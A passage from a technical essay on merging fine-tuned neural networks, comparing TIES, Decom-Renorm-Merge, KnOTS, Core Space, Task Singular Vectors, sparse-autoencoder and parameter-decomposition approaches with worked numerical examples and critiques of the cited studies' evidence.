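Trimming task A's delta removes its smaller entry. This reduces the intended effect on $f_2$ from 1 to 0.75 and increases the suppression of $f_3$ from 0.5 to 0.75. If $f_3$ is already present at strength 1, the full delta lowers its reading to 0.5, and the trimmed delta lowers it to 0.25. Trimming changes the delta from $f_2$ to $\tfrac12 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3$, so it now adds half of the intended feature and subtracts half of another.

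Sign election can also go wrong here. Suppose TIES merges the two deltas without trimming. The signs don't conflict at position 1, where both entries are −0.5, and only model A has a nonzero entry at position 2. Disjoint averaging therefore returns (−0.5, 0.866), which is exactly model A's delta. This does lower $f_1$ by the 0.5 that task B needed, but only because $f_1$ and $f_2$ point partly in opposite directions.

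Because the example has only two coordinates, it exaggerates how concentrated the damage would be. Trimming turns task A's delta by 30 degrees, and all of the error falls on three features. In a large delta whose entries follow a normal distribution, keeping the largest 20% would turn it by about 36 degrees, but the error would usually spread over many features and change each only a little. This may be one reason trimming often does less harm in practice than the example suggests.

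### What mixing implies for merging

Mixing is a reason to be wary of trimming and sign election, but not of plain addition. In the last row of the table, every effect is the sum of the effects of the two separate deltas. The reading of $f_2$ rises by 1.25 instead of 1 because weakening $f_1$ also raises $f_2$ a little. The extra 0.25 comes from the overlap between the features, and no change of axes would remove it.

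Mixing also doesn't imply that an SVD will find the right axes. In the example, a joint SVD of the two deltas gives a stronger axis at (−0.60, 0.80), only 7 degrees from $f_2$. The other axis has to be perpendicular, at (0.80, 0.60). It is 37 degrees from the line through $f_1$, which task B changed, and 23 degrees from the line through $f_3$, which neither task changed. No rotation of two perpendicular axes can align them with all three features.

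Chaichana and colleagues acknowledge that an SVD identifies a subspace, not the exact feature. Their appendix also describes networks as encoding more features than they have dimensions, in which case there are too few perpendicular axes for each feature to have its own. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* accepts that parameters are mixed but rejects linear orthogonalization as a remedy, arguing that it distorts what the models have learned, just as pruning by position does.

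Even if we knew the right feature directions, we might not be able to tell what a delta means. Task B's delta equals both $-\tfrac12 f_1$ and $\tfrac12 f_2+\tfrac12 f_3$. Preferring the first reading requires assuming that fine-tuning changes few features at a time.

### An inference without a direct test

Chaichana and colleagues infer that the same position doesn't mean the same thing in different models. They never test whether a given neuron or entry plays the same role in two of their models. Their experiments measure the accuracy of merged models, how evenly pruning affects different directions, and how often the signs of entries agree.

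Chance could explain most of the sign agreement measured between fine-tuned models, so it offers little support for the idea that positions are comparable. After Chaichana and colleagues pruned the original deltas, an average of 86.6% of entries shared the majority sign at their position for the image model ViT-B/32, and 91.0% did for Llama 3.1 8B. If each model keeps a fifth of its entries, the default setting, many positions retain only one entry, which counts as full agreement. Random signs at randomly chosen positions would therefore still produce about 85% agreement for the eight image tasks and 90% for the five language tasks. Even random signs wouldn't show that positions have lost their shared meaning, since unrelated tasks could push the same connection in different directions.

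The opposing view has much the same weakness. Song and Zheng offer it as an explanation of why siblings merge better than independently trained models. Crisostomi more cautiously attributes the easy connection between siblings only partly to neuron configurations fixed by pretraining. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* observes that merging methods in general rest on an assumption about where interference arises. But merges can succeed or fail for other reasons, so comparing what each neuron responds to before and after fine-tuning would be more direct.

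## Decomposing weight deltas into a shared basis before editing

*TIES-Merging* (2023) treats each weight as an axis in parameter space, and the sign of a delta's entry as the direction along that axis that lowers the task's loss. Its trimming and sign election steps work on one axis at a time. If each axis mixes several features, an obvious remedy is to apply the same steps in a different basis.

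Decom-Renorm-Merge, by Chaichana and colleagues, expresses all the weight deltas in one new set of directions, applies the steps of TIES there, and converts the result back into ordinary weights.

### Decom-Renorm-Merge step by step

The method treats each weight matrix separately. Take $N$ fine-tuned models and a matrix with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs. Placing the $N$ deltas side by side gives a wide matrix with $m$ rows and $Nn$ columns, and a single SVD takes it apart:

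$$\big[\Delta W^{(1)}\;\;\Delta W^{(2)}\;\cdots\;\Delta W^{(N)}\big]=U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are output directions that all the models share, and $\Sigma$ contains the strength $\sigma_i$ of each. The factor $V^{\top}$ has one row per direction and $Nn$ columns. Cutting it after every $n$ columns gives each model a block of its own, from which one can rebuild that model's delta exactly:

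$$\Delta W^{(t)}=U\,\Sigma\,V_t^{\top}$$

A full row of $V^{\top}$ has length one, but the piece that belongs to a single model is usually shorter. Suppose the legal model accounts for 99% of the squared size of the deltas along direction $i$, and the code model for 1%. The legal model's piece then has length 0.995 and the code model's has length 0.1. Renormalization stretches every piece $v_{t,i}$ to length one and moves its old length into the strength:

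$$\tilde v_{t,i}=\frac{v_{t,i}}{\lVert v_{t,i}\rVert},\qquad \sigma_{t,i}=\sigma_i\,\lVert v_{t,i}\rVert$$

If a model doesn't use direction $i$ at all, its piece is all zeros and the formula would divide by zero, so that row should stay at zero.

The TIES steps follow. Trimming keeps the largest 20% of the rescaled entries, ranked across all the models together. Multiplying the strengths back in gives the numbers that take part in the vote, and the elected signs are

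$$S=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_t \Sigma_t\,\tilde V_t^{\top}\Big)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ contains model $t$'s own strengths $\sigma_{t,i}$. Disjoint averaging then works as in ordinary TIES, with $k_{ij}$ for the number of entries left at each position after the vote:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{k_{ij}}\sum_t \lambda_t\,\big(\Sigma_t\,\tilde V_t^{\top}\big)_{ij},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{merged}}=U\,C$$

The coefficients $\lambda_t$ equal 1 by default. The last step adds the merged delta to the base matrix. Biases and similar parameters have no matrix to decompose, so the method takes a weighted average of them instead.

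Renormalization looks as if it alters the deltas, but before trimming it changes nothing. The old length leaves $V_t$ and enters $\Sigma_t$, so their product stays the same:

$$\Sigma_t\,\tilde V_t^{\top}=\Sigma\,V_t^{\top}=U^{\top}\Delta W^{(t)}$$

The right-hand side is the original delta with its outputs measured along the new directions. Rescaling therefore affects only which entries trimming removes. Without it, a direction that a model uses weakly has small entries throughout, and trimming can remove the whole row. Chaichana and colleagues removed half of the entries in middle layers of ViT-B/32 and Llama 3.1 8B. Some directions lost nearly all their entries without rescaling, but each lost about half with it. They found rescaling essential to the accuracy of their merges.

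### A worked example

Take two deltas with two inputs and two outputs, in which only the first input has any effect:

$$\Delta A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Fine-tuning on task A made input 1 raise both outputs, while fine-tuning on task B made it raise output 1 and lower output 2. The two changes are perpendicular, so a single matrix could contain both in full.

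Without trimming, TIES averages 2 and 1 to 1.5 at the first position. At the second position, 2 and −1 have opposite signs, so TIES elects the plus sign and keeps only the 2. The merged first column is (1.5, 2), so output 2 rises more than output 1, the opposite of what task B required.

The joint SVD of the two deltas gives the output directions (1, 1)/$\sqrt2$ and (1, −1)/$\sqrt2$, with singular values 2.83 and 1.41. Delta A lies entirely along one direction and delta B along the other, so in this basis each delta is zero where the other is nonzero. Their signs therefore can't conflict, and disjoint averaging keeps both entries at full size. Mapping back to the original basis gives (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

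| First column | Output 1 | Output 2 | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta A | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Delta B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| TIES on the raw entries | 1.5 | 2 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| TIES in the joint basis | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Plain average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

I chose these numbers to favour the method. Plain addition also gives (3, 1), so the example shows how a change of basis can fix sign election but doesn't show that sign election was needed here.

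It also depends on the two changes being exactly perpendicular. If delta B's first column is (1.01, −0.99) instead of (1, −1), the joint directions barely turn, but each delta gains a tiny component along the other's direction. Delta B's component along the stronger direction is 0.02 and has the same sign as A's 2.83, so disjoint averaging counts both entries and divides their sum by two. The merged column falls from (3, 1) to about (2, 0). The result of TIES on the raw entries barely changes, from (1.5, 2) to (1.505, 2).

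Trimming is supposed to remove such small entries, but it can't here after renormalization, because each row has a single nonzero entry, which rescaling turns into 1 or −1 however small it was. Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of entries per row, and when eight models each keep a fifth of their entries, trimming leaves an average of 1.6 per position. Weak entries should therefore cause less dilution than in the example. They will still cause some, because every direction keeps some entries in every model that uses it, however weakly.

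### Which way to stack, and why an SVD

Placing the deltas side by side gives the models common output directions. Chaichana and colleagues call this the horizontal variant, DRM-H. The vertical variant, DRM-V, stacks the deltas on top of each other and gives the models common input directions:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta W^{(1)}\\ \vdots\\ \Delta W^{(N)}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}U_1\\ \vdots\\ U_N\end{bmatrix}\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

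Rescaling, trimming and voting then apply to the blocks $U_t$.

Either way, only one side of the matrix gets new axes. In the horizontal variant, an entry in row 5, column 9 of a model's block links shared output direction 5 to raw input coordinate 9. If raw positions are unreliable, this variant fixes the problem for outputs but not for inputs.

This matters most in MLP blocks, where the neurons form a privileged basis and the axes of the residual stream do not. The rows of an MLP's first matrix are neurons. The horizontal variant mixes these rows and still compares entries along the residual stream's axes, when it should probably do the reverse. In the second matrix, where the neurons are the inputs, it mixes the residual stream's axes and leaves the neurons intact. One could therefore choose the variant separately for each matrix, but Chaichana and colleagues use the same one throughout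 a model.

They suggest that differences between the variants may come from the shape of the matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the key and value matrices have more columns than rows, so the horizontal variant compares vectors with more entries there than the vertical one does. Random vectors with more entries are more likely to be nearly perpendicular, which may reduce interference. In their experiments, the horizontal variant was the safer choice with default settings, but the vertical one sometimes overtook it after tuning.

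Other decompositions could also supply a shared basis. Chaichana and colleagues chose the SVD partly because it separates directions from strengths, which lets them trim by one and vote with the other. It also treats the models as equals regardless of their order. The shared directions in $U$ depend only on the sum

$$\sum_t \Delta W^{(t)}\,\Delta W^{(t)\top}$$

and a sum doesn't change when its terms trade places. (It does give larger deltas more influence. A delta twice the size of another counts four times as much.) The SVD leaves the sign of each direction open, but reversing a shared direction reverses the matching row in every model, so the outcome of the vote is the same after mapping back.

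A QR decomposition takes less computation. It writes a matrix as perpendicular directions $Q$ times a triangular matrix $R$, whose entries below the diagonal are zero. But the first direction in $Q$ is the first column of the first delta, scaled to length one, so changing the order of the models changes the basis. The triangular shape of $R$ also gives the first model's block many more zeros than the others, which would bias any step that counts nonzero entries.

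The canonical polyadic decomposition is more attractive in principle. It stacks the deltas as layers of a three-dimensional array and looks for pieces that all the models share on both sides:

$$\Delta W^{(t)}\approx\sum_r \lambda_r\,a_{r,t}\;b_r\,c_r^{\top}$$

Here $b_r$ is an output direction, $c_r$ is an input direction, and $a_{r,t}$ measures how much model $t$ uses the piece. Merging could then compare one number per piece instead of raw coordinates. Chaichana and colleagues tried this and gave up because the computation took hours even for ViT-B/32, their smallest model. Finding the right number of pieces is also computationally intractable in general.

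### Other methods that edit entries in a new basis

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) introduced a very similar method, KnOTS, some months before Decom-Renorm-Merge. KnOTS also places the deltas side by side, applies one SVD and splits the right-hand factor by model. It then merges the blocks with an existing rule, such as TIES or DARE. With plain addition the change of basis has no effect, because

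$$\sum_t\alpha_t\,U\,\Sigma\,V_t^{\top}=\sum_t\alpha_t\,\Delta W^{(t)}$$

The two methods differ mainly in how they trim. KnOTS ranks the entries of $\Sigma V_t^{\top}$, which still include the strengths, so weak directions lose their entries first. In the altered example above, keeping only the largest entry of each delta on this scale removes the specks and gives (3.00, 0.99). However, this trimming may entirely remove a direction that is weak overall but important to one task. Decom-Renorm-Merge instead protects every direction, including those that may be noise.

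A difference between LoRA and fully fine-tuned models motivated KnOTS. The KnOTS paper compares the outputs that different models' deltas produce from the same inputs, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of activations. The outputs were very similar across fully fine-tuned models but much less so across LoRA models. The similarity rose sharply when the blocks $V_t^{\top}$ replaced the deltas in this comparison, and the paper takes this as a sign that KnOTS aligns the models.

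This evidence is weaker than it looks. Rotating activations doesn't affect CKA, so expressing the outputs in the basis $U$ can't have changed the score. The rise must come from leaving out $\Sigma$, which makes weak directions count as much as strong ones.

KnOTS is also slow, because it decomposes full-size matrices even when each delta is a product of two thin ones. Panariello, Marczak and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, work with the thin matrices directly. They place the $B$ matrices of all the models side by side and the $A$ matrices on top of each other, then apply an SVD to each stack. The $B$ stack gives a set of shared output directions, $U_B$, and the $A$ stack a set of shared input directions, $V_A$. Each delta becomes a small core matrix:

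$$M^{(t)}=U_B^{\top}\,B^{(t)}A^{(t)}\,V_A$$

For six LoRA models of inner dimension 16, a core matrix is 96 by 96, or about 9,000 numbers, regardless of the original delta's size. The shared directions cover every delta's input and output directions, so $U_B M^{(t)} V_A^{\top}$ reproduces the original delta exactly. Merging six versions of Llama 3 8B with TIES took 8 seconds in Core Space and 3,000 seconds in KnOTS.

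Unlike KnOTS and Decom-Renorm-Merge, Core Space changes both the input and output axes. Each entry of a core matrix links a shared input direction to a shared output direction instead of linking raw coordinates. Some merging rules, such as TIES and DARE, treat each entry of the core matrices separately, while others that Panariello and colleagues tried work on whole matrices. Plain addition again gives the same result as in the original weights. The basis is somewhat arbitrary because many different pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same LoRA delta.

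*PGSB* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Finding the subspace that the deltas occupy doesn't determine which axes to use within it, because rotating a set of perpendicular axes within the subspace gives another set that covers it. Adding the deltas gives the same result whichever set is used, but the result of TIES depends on the choice of axes.

Their method, Pretrained-Guided Shared Basis, uses the base model's weights to choose. It finds shared output directions $U_L$ and input directions $U_R$ from the deltas, with strengths $\Sigma_L$ and $\Sigma_R$, and then looks at how the base matrix $W_0$ connects them:

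$$T=\Sigma_L\,\big(U_L^{\top}W_0\,U_R\big)\,\Sigma_R$$

A large entry in $T$ means that the base model strongly links a particular input direction to a particular output direction, and that both matter to the fine-tuned models. Each direction is usually linked to several others. An SVD of $T$ gives two rotations, one for the input directions and one for the output directions, that leave each output axis linked to only one input axis. Liu and colleagues express the deltas in these rotated axes and then apply TIES or another rule.

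They argue that because TIES decides about each entry separately, connections that belong together should sit in one entry. But the rotation achieves this for the base model's weights, scaled by the strengths, and not for the deltas that TIES edits. Fine-tuning may not change features along the same axes, so the choice of rotation is a reasonable guess that needs experimental support.

### Methods that only recombine directions

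*Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) compares directions instead of single entries. It applies a separate SVD to each delta, so each task starts with its own directions. The paper attributes interference to overlap between the directions of different tasks. If two tasks have similar input and output directions, an input meant for one will also trigger the other's change.

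Their merging method keeps only the strongest pieces of each delta, a share of $1/T$ for $T$ tasks. With eight tasks and 768 dimensions, it keeps 96 pieces per task and 768 in total, the most that can all be perpendicular. Keeping only 3% of the pieces lowered the average accuracy of fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models on 20 tasks by just 1.5%. Crisostomi later explained that a few pieces are enough because a delta behaves approximately like a gradient, the direction of steepest change in the loss, and a few pieces tend to make up most of a gradient.

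The method then collects the output directions of all tasks in one matrix and the input directions in another, and replaces each matrix with the closest one whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. An SVD does this too. If the collected output directions are $U=P\,D\,Q^{\top}$, the replacement is $U_\perp=P\,Q^{\top}$. The merged delta is

$$\alpha\,U_\perp\,\Sigma\,V_\perp^{\top}$$

with the original strengths in $\Sigma$ and a scaling factor $\alpha$. There is no trimming of entries, no vote on signs and no disjoint averaging.

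The replacement changes what the pieces do. Two directions 60 degrees apart each tilt outward by 15 degrees. In the worked example, the two deltas' output directions are already perpendicular, but both deltas act only on input 1. Their input directions therefore coincide, and each has to tilt by 45 degrees. With $\alpha=1$, the merged first column shrinks to about (2.1, 0.7), and input 2, which neither delta affected, gains an equally large effect. Complete overlap is an extreme case, and directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions usually overlap less. But making directions perpendicular can cause errors as well as remove them. Here, plain addition would have kept both changes without interference between their outputs.

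Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging*, keep the directions and solve for how to combine them. They want the merged matrix to respond to an input feature from any of the tasks with output in the same direction as that task's own matrix would give. They show that finding such a matrix means solving a system of linear equations.

A simplified case with one piece per task shows how such equations work. Let task A's piece have output direction $u_A$, input direction $v_A$ and strength $\sigma_A$, and likewise for B. The merged delta is $c_A\,u_Av_A^{\top}+c_B\,u_Bv_B^{\top}$ with unknown strengths $c_A$ and $c_B$. Requiring each input direction to produce the original amount along its own output direction gives

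$$c_A+\rho\,c_B=\sigma_A,\qquad \rho\,c_A+c_B=\sigma_B,\qquad \rho=(u_A\cdot u_B)(v_A\cdot v_B)$$

The number $\rho$ measures how much the two pieces overlap. If both original strengths are 1 and $\rho$ is 0.25, plain addition would produce 1.25 along each output direction. The equations reduce both strengths to 0.8, which brings the total back to 1. In the worked example, the output directions are perpendicular, so $\rho$ is zero, the strengths do not change, and the answer is (3, 1).

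*Task Singular Vectors* changes directions and keeps their strengths, while these equations do the reverse. Both approaches assume that the directions from a delta's SVD are worth preserving, and Qiu and colleagues treat them as the features that fine-tuning added.

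## The objection that singular vectors are not features either

Decom-Renorm-Merge, KnOTS and *Task Singular Vectors* all rely on perpendicular directions that an SVD ranks by strength. Some researchers agree that raw entries mix features but doubt that singular vectors separate them. They point out that a network may have more features than a perpendicular basis has axes, and that a direction's strength measures how large a change is, not how much effect it has.

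### Perpendicular axes and overlapping features

New perpendicular axes can separate features that are only rotated, but not features in superposition. Shi and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring large learned dictionaries to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

Even two features can defeat an SVD if their directions overlap. Suppose fine-tuning makes input 1 add the feature $f_1=(0.866,\,0.5)$ and input 2 add the feature $f_2=(0.866,\,-0.5)$. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, and the delta is

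$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.866&0.866\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's SVD gives the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 1.22 and 0.71. Neither direction is a feature, and the stronger one lies 30 degrees from each feature. This does no harm if both components are kept. But if a method keeps only the stronger one, both inputs produce the same output, (0.866, 0), and the two features are indistinguishable to later layers.

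How much this matters in practice is less clear. Gargiulo and colleagues lost little accuracy when they kept only 3% of the singular directions in each delta, so discarding the rest can't have disrupted many features that mattered to those image classifiers. The problem may be worse in merging, because the remaining directions also have to work alongside those from other tasks.

### Strength and function

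Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, object to the ranking. Cutting off an SVD gives the closest approximation to the numbers in a matrix, but the calculation ignores the inputs that the matrix will receive. If a method keeps the $k$ strongest pieces of a delta, the average squared error in the layer's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x-\widehat{\Delta W}x\rVert^2=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i\cdot x)^2\big]$$

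where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of piece $i$ and $v_i$ its input direction. The last factor measures how much typical inputs use that direction. Suppose one piece has strength 3, but inputs typically reach only 0.1 along its direction. Another has strength 1, and inputs reach 2. Losing them would cause squared errors of 0.09 and 4 respectively. An SVD would discard the second piece before the first, although it does over forty times as much.

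Li and colleagues therefore build the basis from activations. For each task, they run 32 unlabelled examples through the fine-tuned model and collect the inputs to a layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. They then compute how the delta shifts the layer's outputs and apply PCA to the result:

$$\Delta O = X\,\Delta W^{\top}$$

The method finds perpendicular output directions and ranks them by how much the outputs shift along them. The leading directions form the task's essential subspace. If $\hat P$ has these directions as columns, the reduced delta is $\hat P\hat P^{\top}\Delta W$, and the expected error is the sum of the variances along the discarded directions. The method then merges the tasks' leading directions much as *Task Singular Vectors* does.

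This corrects the ranking but not the shortage of axes, because PCA also returns perpendicular directions. In the 60-degree example, PCA finds the same axes as the SVD if the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount.

The method also rescales the deltas. It multiplies parts of them by the square of their relative size, comparing tasks, input dimensions and layers in turn, so that large changes grow and small ones shrink. Li and colleagues support this with experiments in which the largest changes were the most useful to add. It is still an odd companion to the complaint that size isn't function. On 20 image tasks, the average accuracies were:

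| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Task Singular Vectors | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| Essential subspace, no rescaling | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Essential subspace with rescaling | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 91.3 | 93.2 |

The new basis alone added 1.0 point on ViT-B/32 and 2.2 on ViT-B/16, and rescaling added another 3.2 and 2.1. Function-based ranking therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only part of the method's lead.

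Another experiment makes it less certain what the basis captures. On eight tasks, ViT-B/32 scored 88.4 with random examples from each task, 88.4 with examples from a single class and 88.3 with unrelated photographs from ImageNet. This helps anyone who lacks the original data. But if the basis tracked the features that a task specifically needs, one would expect lower scores when it was computed without the task's images. Perhaps it mainly identifies directions that are active for almost any input. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the stable scores to patterns that each fine-tuned model produces regardless of the data.

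### The case for a larger dictionary

*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* addresses the shortage of axes by training a sparse autoencoder on the weight deltas, with four times as many dictionary items as input dimensions, and merging the deltas item by item. It justifies this with a theorem about the limits of orthogonal projection.

The theorem compares weight changes by their effects. If $u$ is a small change to a layer's weights, the layer's activations on input $x$ shift by about $J(x)u$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. The overlap between two changes is then

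$$\langle u,v\rangle_G=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(J(x)u)\cdot(J(x)v)\big]$$

Two weight changes overlap if they tend to push the activations in the same direction. The argument assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights little enough for this linear approximation to hold, that each task's activation shift is a sparse sum of overlapping features, and that for each feature, some weight change can produce it nearly in isolation.

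Let $v_p$ and $v_q$ be two such weight changes of length one, with overlap $\gamma$. Suppose an orthogonal projection $P$ changes each of them by a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem states that

$$|\langle Pv_p,\,Pv_q\rangle_G|\;\ge\;\gamma-2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$$

If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5 and the right-hand side stays positive until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.22. A projection that removes all the interference must therefore distort at least one of the two changes by 22% or more. The method in *Task Singular Vectors* would tilt each change by 15 degrees, a distortion of 26%.

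The inequality is correct, but it doesn't favour a sparse autoencoder over an SVD. The proof uses only general facts about lengths and inner products, and never the fact that $P$ is a projection. The same limit applies to any procedure that returns both changes nearly intact, including encoding and decoding them with a sparse autoencoder. It is also a weak limit when features overlap only slightly. With an overlap of 0.03, a distortion of 1.5% is already enough to make the bound uninformative. The paper's own autoencoder leaves 15% of the variance in the deltas unexplained, which corresponds to an error of about 39% in length. (That figure doesn't weight errors by their effect on activations, so the comparison is rough.)

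According to a companion theorem, a sparse dictionary reduces conflict between tasks. But the theorem assumes that the dictionary items overlap less than the original capability directions do, which is most of what it needs to prove. If the autoencoder had recovered those directions exactly, the dictionary items would overlap just as much.

The same theorem also limits what the dictionary can achieve on its own. Let $z_i$ be the list of item strengths that encodes delta $\tau_i$, let $D$ be the dictionary and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the reconstruction error. Then

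$$\Big\lVert \sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i-D\sum_i\alpha_i z_i\Big\rVert_G\;\le\;\sum_i|\alpha_i|\,\varepsilon_i$$

Adding the codes and decoding the sum gives nearly the same result as adding the deltas. With a perfect dictionary, the results would be identical and the method would reduce to task arithmetic. Any improvement over task arithmetic has to come from reconstruction errors or from combining the codes by a rule other than addition.

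### How the method merges, and what it gains

The method first selects 16 of 197 layers. It nudges the weights of one layer at a time in random directions and records how much the loss changes, which requires no gradients. It then ranks the layers for each task and averages the ranks to make the selection. For each selected layer, it trains an autoencoder on the deltas from all tasks and encodes them, keeping only the most active items. If two tasks use an item similarly, the method averages its values, and otherwise it adds them. The default similarity threshold is only 0.0001, so almost any positive similarity leads to averaging. The method then decodes the result into weights. In the other 181 layers, it adds the deltas.

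The researchers merged three models based on Qwen2.5-7B that specialize in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The merged model averaged 68.49 on the three tests, compared with 67.71 for task arithmetic, the next best method. This lead amounts to 18 more correct answers out of 1,319 in mathematics, one more out of 164 in coding and two more out of 541 in instruction following.

They report a larger gain for four specialists based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, including one trained for safety. The new method averaged 36.48 over seven scores, compared with 33.70 for DELLA, a relative of DARE that considers the size of entries when dropping them. DELLA did better on five of the seven scores. The new method led on social science questions by 5.5 points and on the safety test, where it scored 50.55 and DELLA scored 22.00. Without the safety test, DELLA would lead the average by about 1.5 points.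 DELLA's coding score of exactly 37.00% isn't possible on a single run through all 164 problems, so the researchers may have tested it on a smaller sample.

The most useful comparison replaced the autoencoder with something simpler while keeping the selected layers and the fusion rule. A separate comparison kept the autoencoder but changed the layers. Both merged three specialists based on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

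| What changed | Variant | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full method | 31.56 |
| Basis | Random projection | 31.01 |
| Basis | PCA | 30.80 |
| Layers | Selected by Fisher information | 29.90 |
| Layers | First layers | 28.27 |
| Layers | Random layers | 27.64 |

Replacing the learned dictionary with a random projection lowered the score by about half a point, while replacing the selected layers with random ones lowered it by nearly four. The half-point drop may be noise, because in repeated runs, apparently on the same three tests, the full method averaged 30.61 with a standard deviation of 0.99, below the single scores reported for both PCA and random projection. These results give little reason to think that untangling features produced the gains. Choosing which layers to treat differently seems to matter more.

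### Whether the dictionary items mean anything

The researchers also offer direct evidence of untangling. The overlap between the coordinates that different tasks used fell from 0.337 for the raw deltas to 0.098 for the autoencoder's codes. Much of this fall would happen with any sparse code. The researchers report that 8.33% of the dictionary items are active, and if each task picked that share at random, a task would share about 0.083 of its items with another. This baseline is a calculation, not a measurement from the paper, but it is close to the observed overlap. Overlap near chance could mean that the tasks have separate features or that the dictionary assigns items arbitrarily.

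To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to test what individual items do, for example by removing one from a delta and seeing which behaviour changes. The paper contains no such test. Its diagnostics cover reconstruction error, sparsity, unused items and the overlap between dictionary directions.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the true directions were known. They generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 items. When some features were much more common than others, two widely used designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The best design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while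 another recovered almost none. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* uses a TopK design, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether the features in a weight delta resemble the equally common features in this experiment.

Trimming might not be safe even with the correct features. One can measure the connection between two features by reading a weight matrix along the direction of the earlier feature and the direction of the later one. If other features overlap with these directions, the result also includes some of their connections. Shi and colleagues report that, for a feature in a one-layer language model, Olah and colleagues found that leakage of this kind was similar in size to the real connections. A toy model reproduced the problem, and no size threshold could separate real connections from leakage. Olah and colleagues describe their findings as low-confidence, but if they are right,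 an entry may be large because of leakage even in a feature basis.

### Splitting weights by what they do

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid both limits of the SVD. It splits trained weights into components that can outnumber the dimensions and judges each component by its effect on the network's output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

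In attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest of these methods, the components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found it too costly and too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses rank-one pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction like the pieces of an SVD:

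$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

The directions need not be perpendicular. A second trained function estimates how important each piece is for a given input. During training, the method randomly weakens the pieces judged unimportant and penalises any resulting change in the network's output. A piece with small numbers can therefore matter more than one with large numbers, which may be irrelevant on most inputs.

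Random weakening may miss the combinations that do the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for these combinations during training. They applied this version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Between about 6,500 and 7,000 pieces remained in use, whether they allowed half as many pieces as in the main run or four times as many. If the dictionary had kept splitting features more finely as it grew, the number in use would have risen.

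They also edited the model by hand. Goodfire, the company where half of the researchers work, describes how they found a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and changed its output so that the model completes every emoticon with an "o", making a shocked face. The side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still performed better overall. The autoencoder for weight deltas lacks this kind of evidence, in which someone predicts what a piece does, changes it and sees the expected result. The separation is not complete, however. Shi and colleagues note that a longer search still found ways to change the model's output drastically by removing supposedly unimportant pieces.

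Larger models seem harder to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four text examples that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 22% of the time with VPD's pieces, compared with 20% for guessing and 57% with pieces from their own method, ASPD. They also removed pieces chosen to affect a particular feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces, while VPD did no better than random removal.

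ASPD links each piece to a feature in the model's activations. Cao and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and we can't tell from the weights alone which one the model uses. Their argument applies equally to a dictionary trained only on weight deltas, as in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*.

Researchers have so far used parameter decomposition mainly on whole weight matrices. Cao and colleagues suggest using it to find which mechanisms fine-tuning changed, an approach they call parameter diffing, but leave this to future work. In the personal blog post *SVD and VPD*, bigsnarfdude comes closer to this, treating the main singular direction of a fine-tuning delta as meaningful and presenting VPD as a way to check whether such a direction affects what the model computes.

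Merging two fine-tuned models piece by piece would also require either a common set of pieces for both models or a way to tell which pieces correspond. One could hold the base weights fixed, split only the delta, and find which pieces the fine-tuned model needs for each input. But doing this separately for a legal model and a code model would give two unrelated sets of pieces.

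## Whether neurons keep their roles during fine-tuning

Shared-basis methods and edits to raw entries both become unreliable if neurons drift, meaning that they take on different functions in different fine-tuned models. Some researchers have tested for drift by checking whether a neuron's incoming weights still resemble its old ones, and others by checking whether it still responds to the same inputs, but a neuron can pass one test and fail the other.

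### Two studies of vision networks

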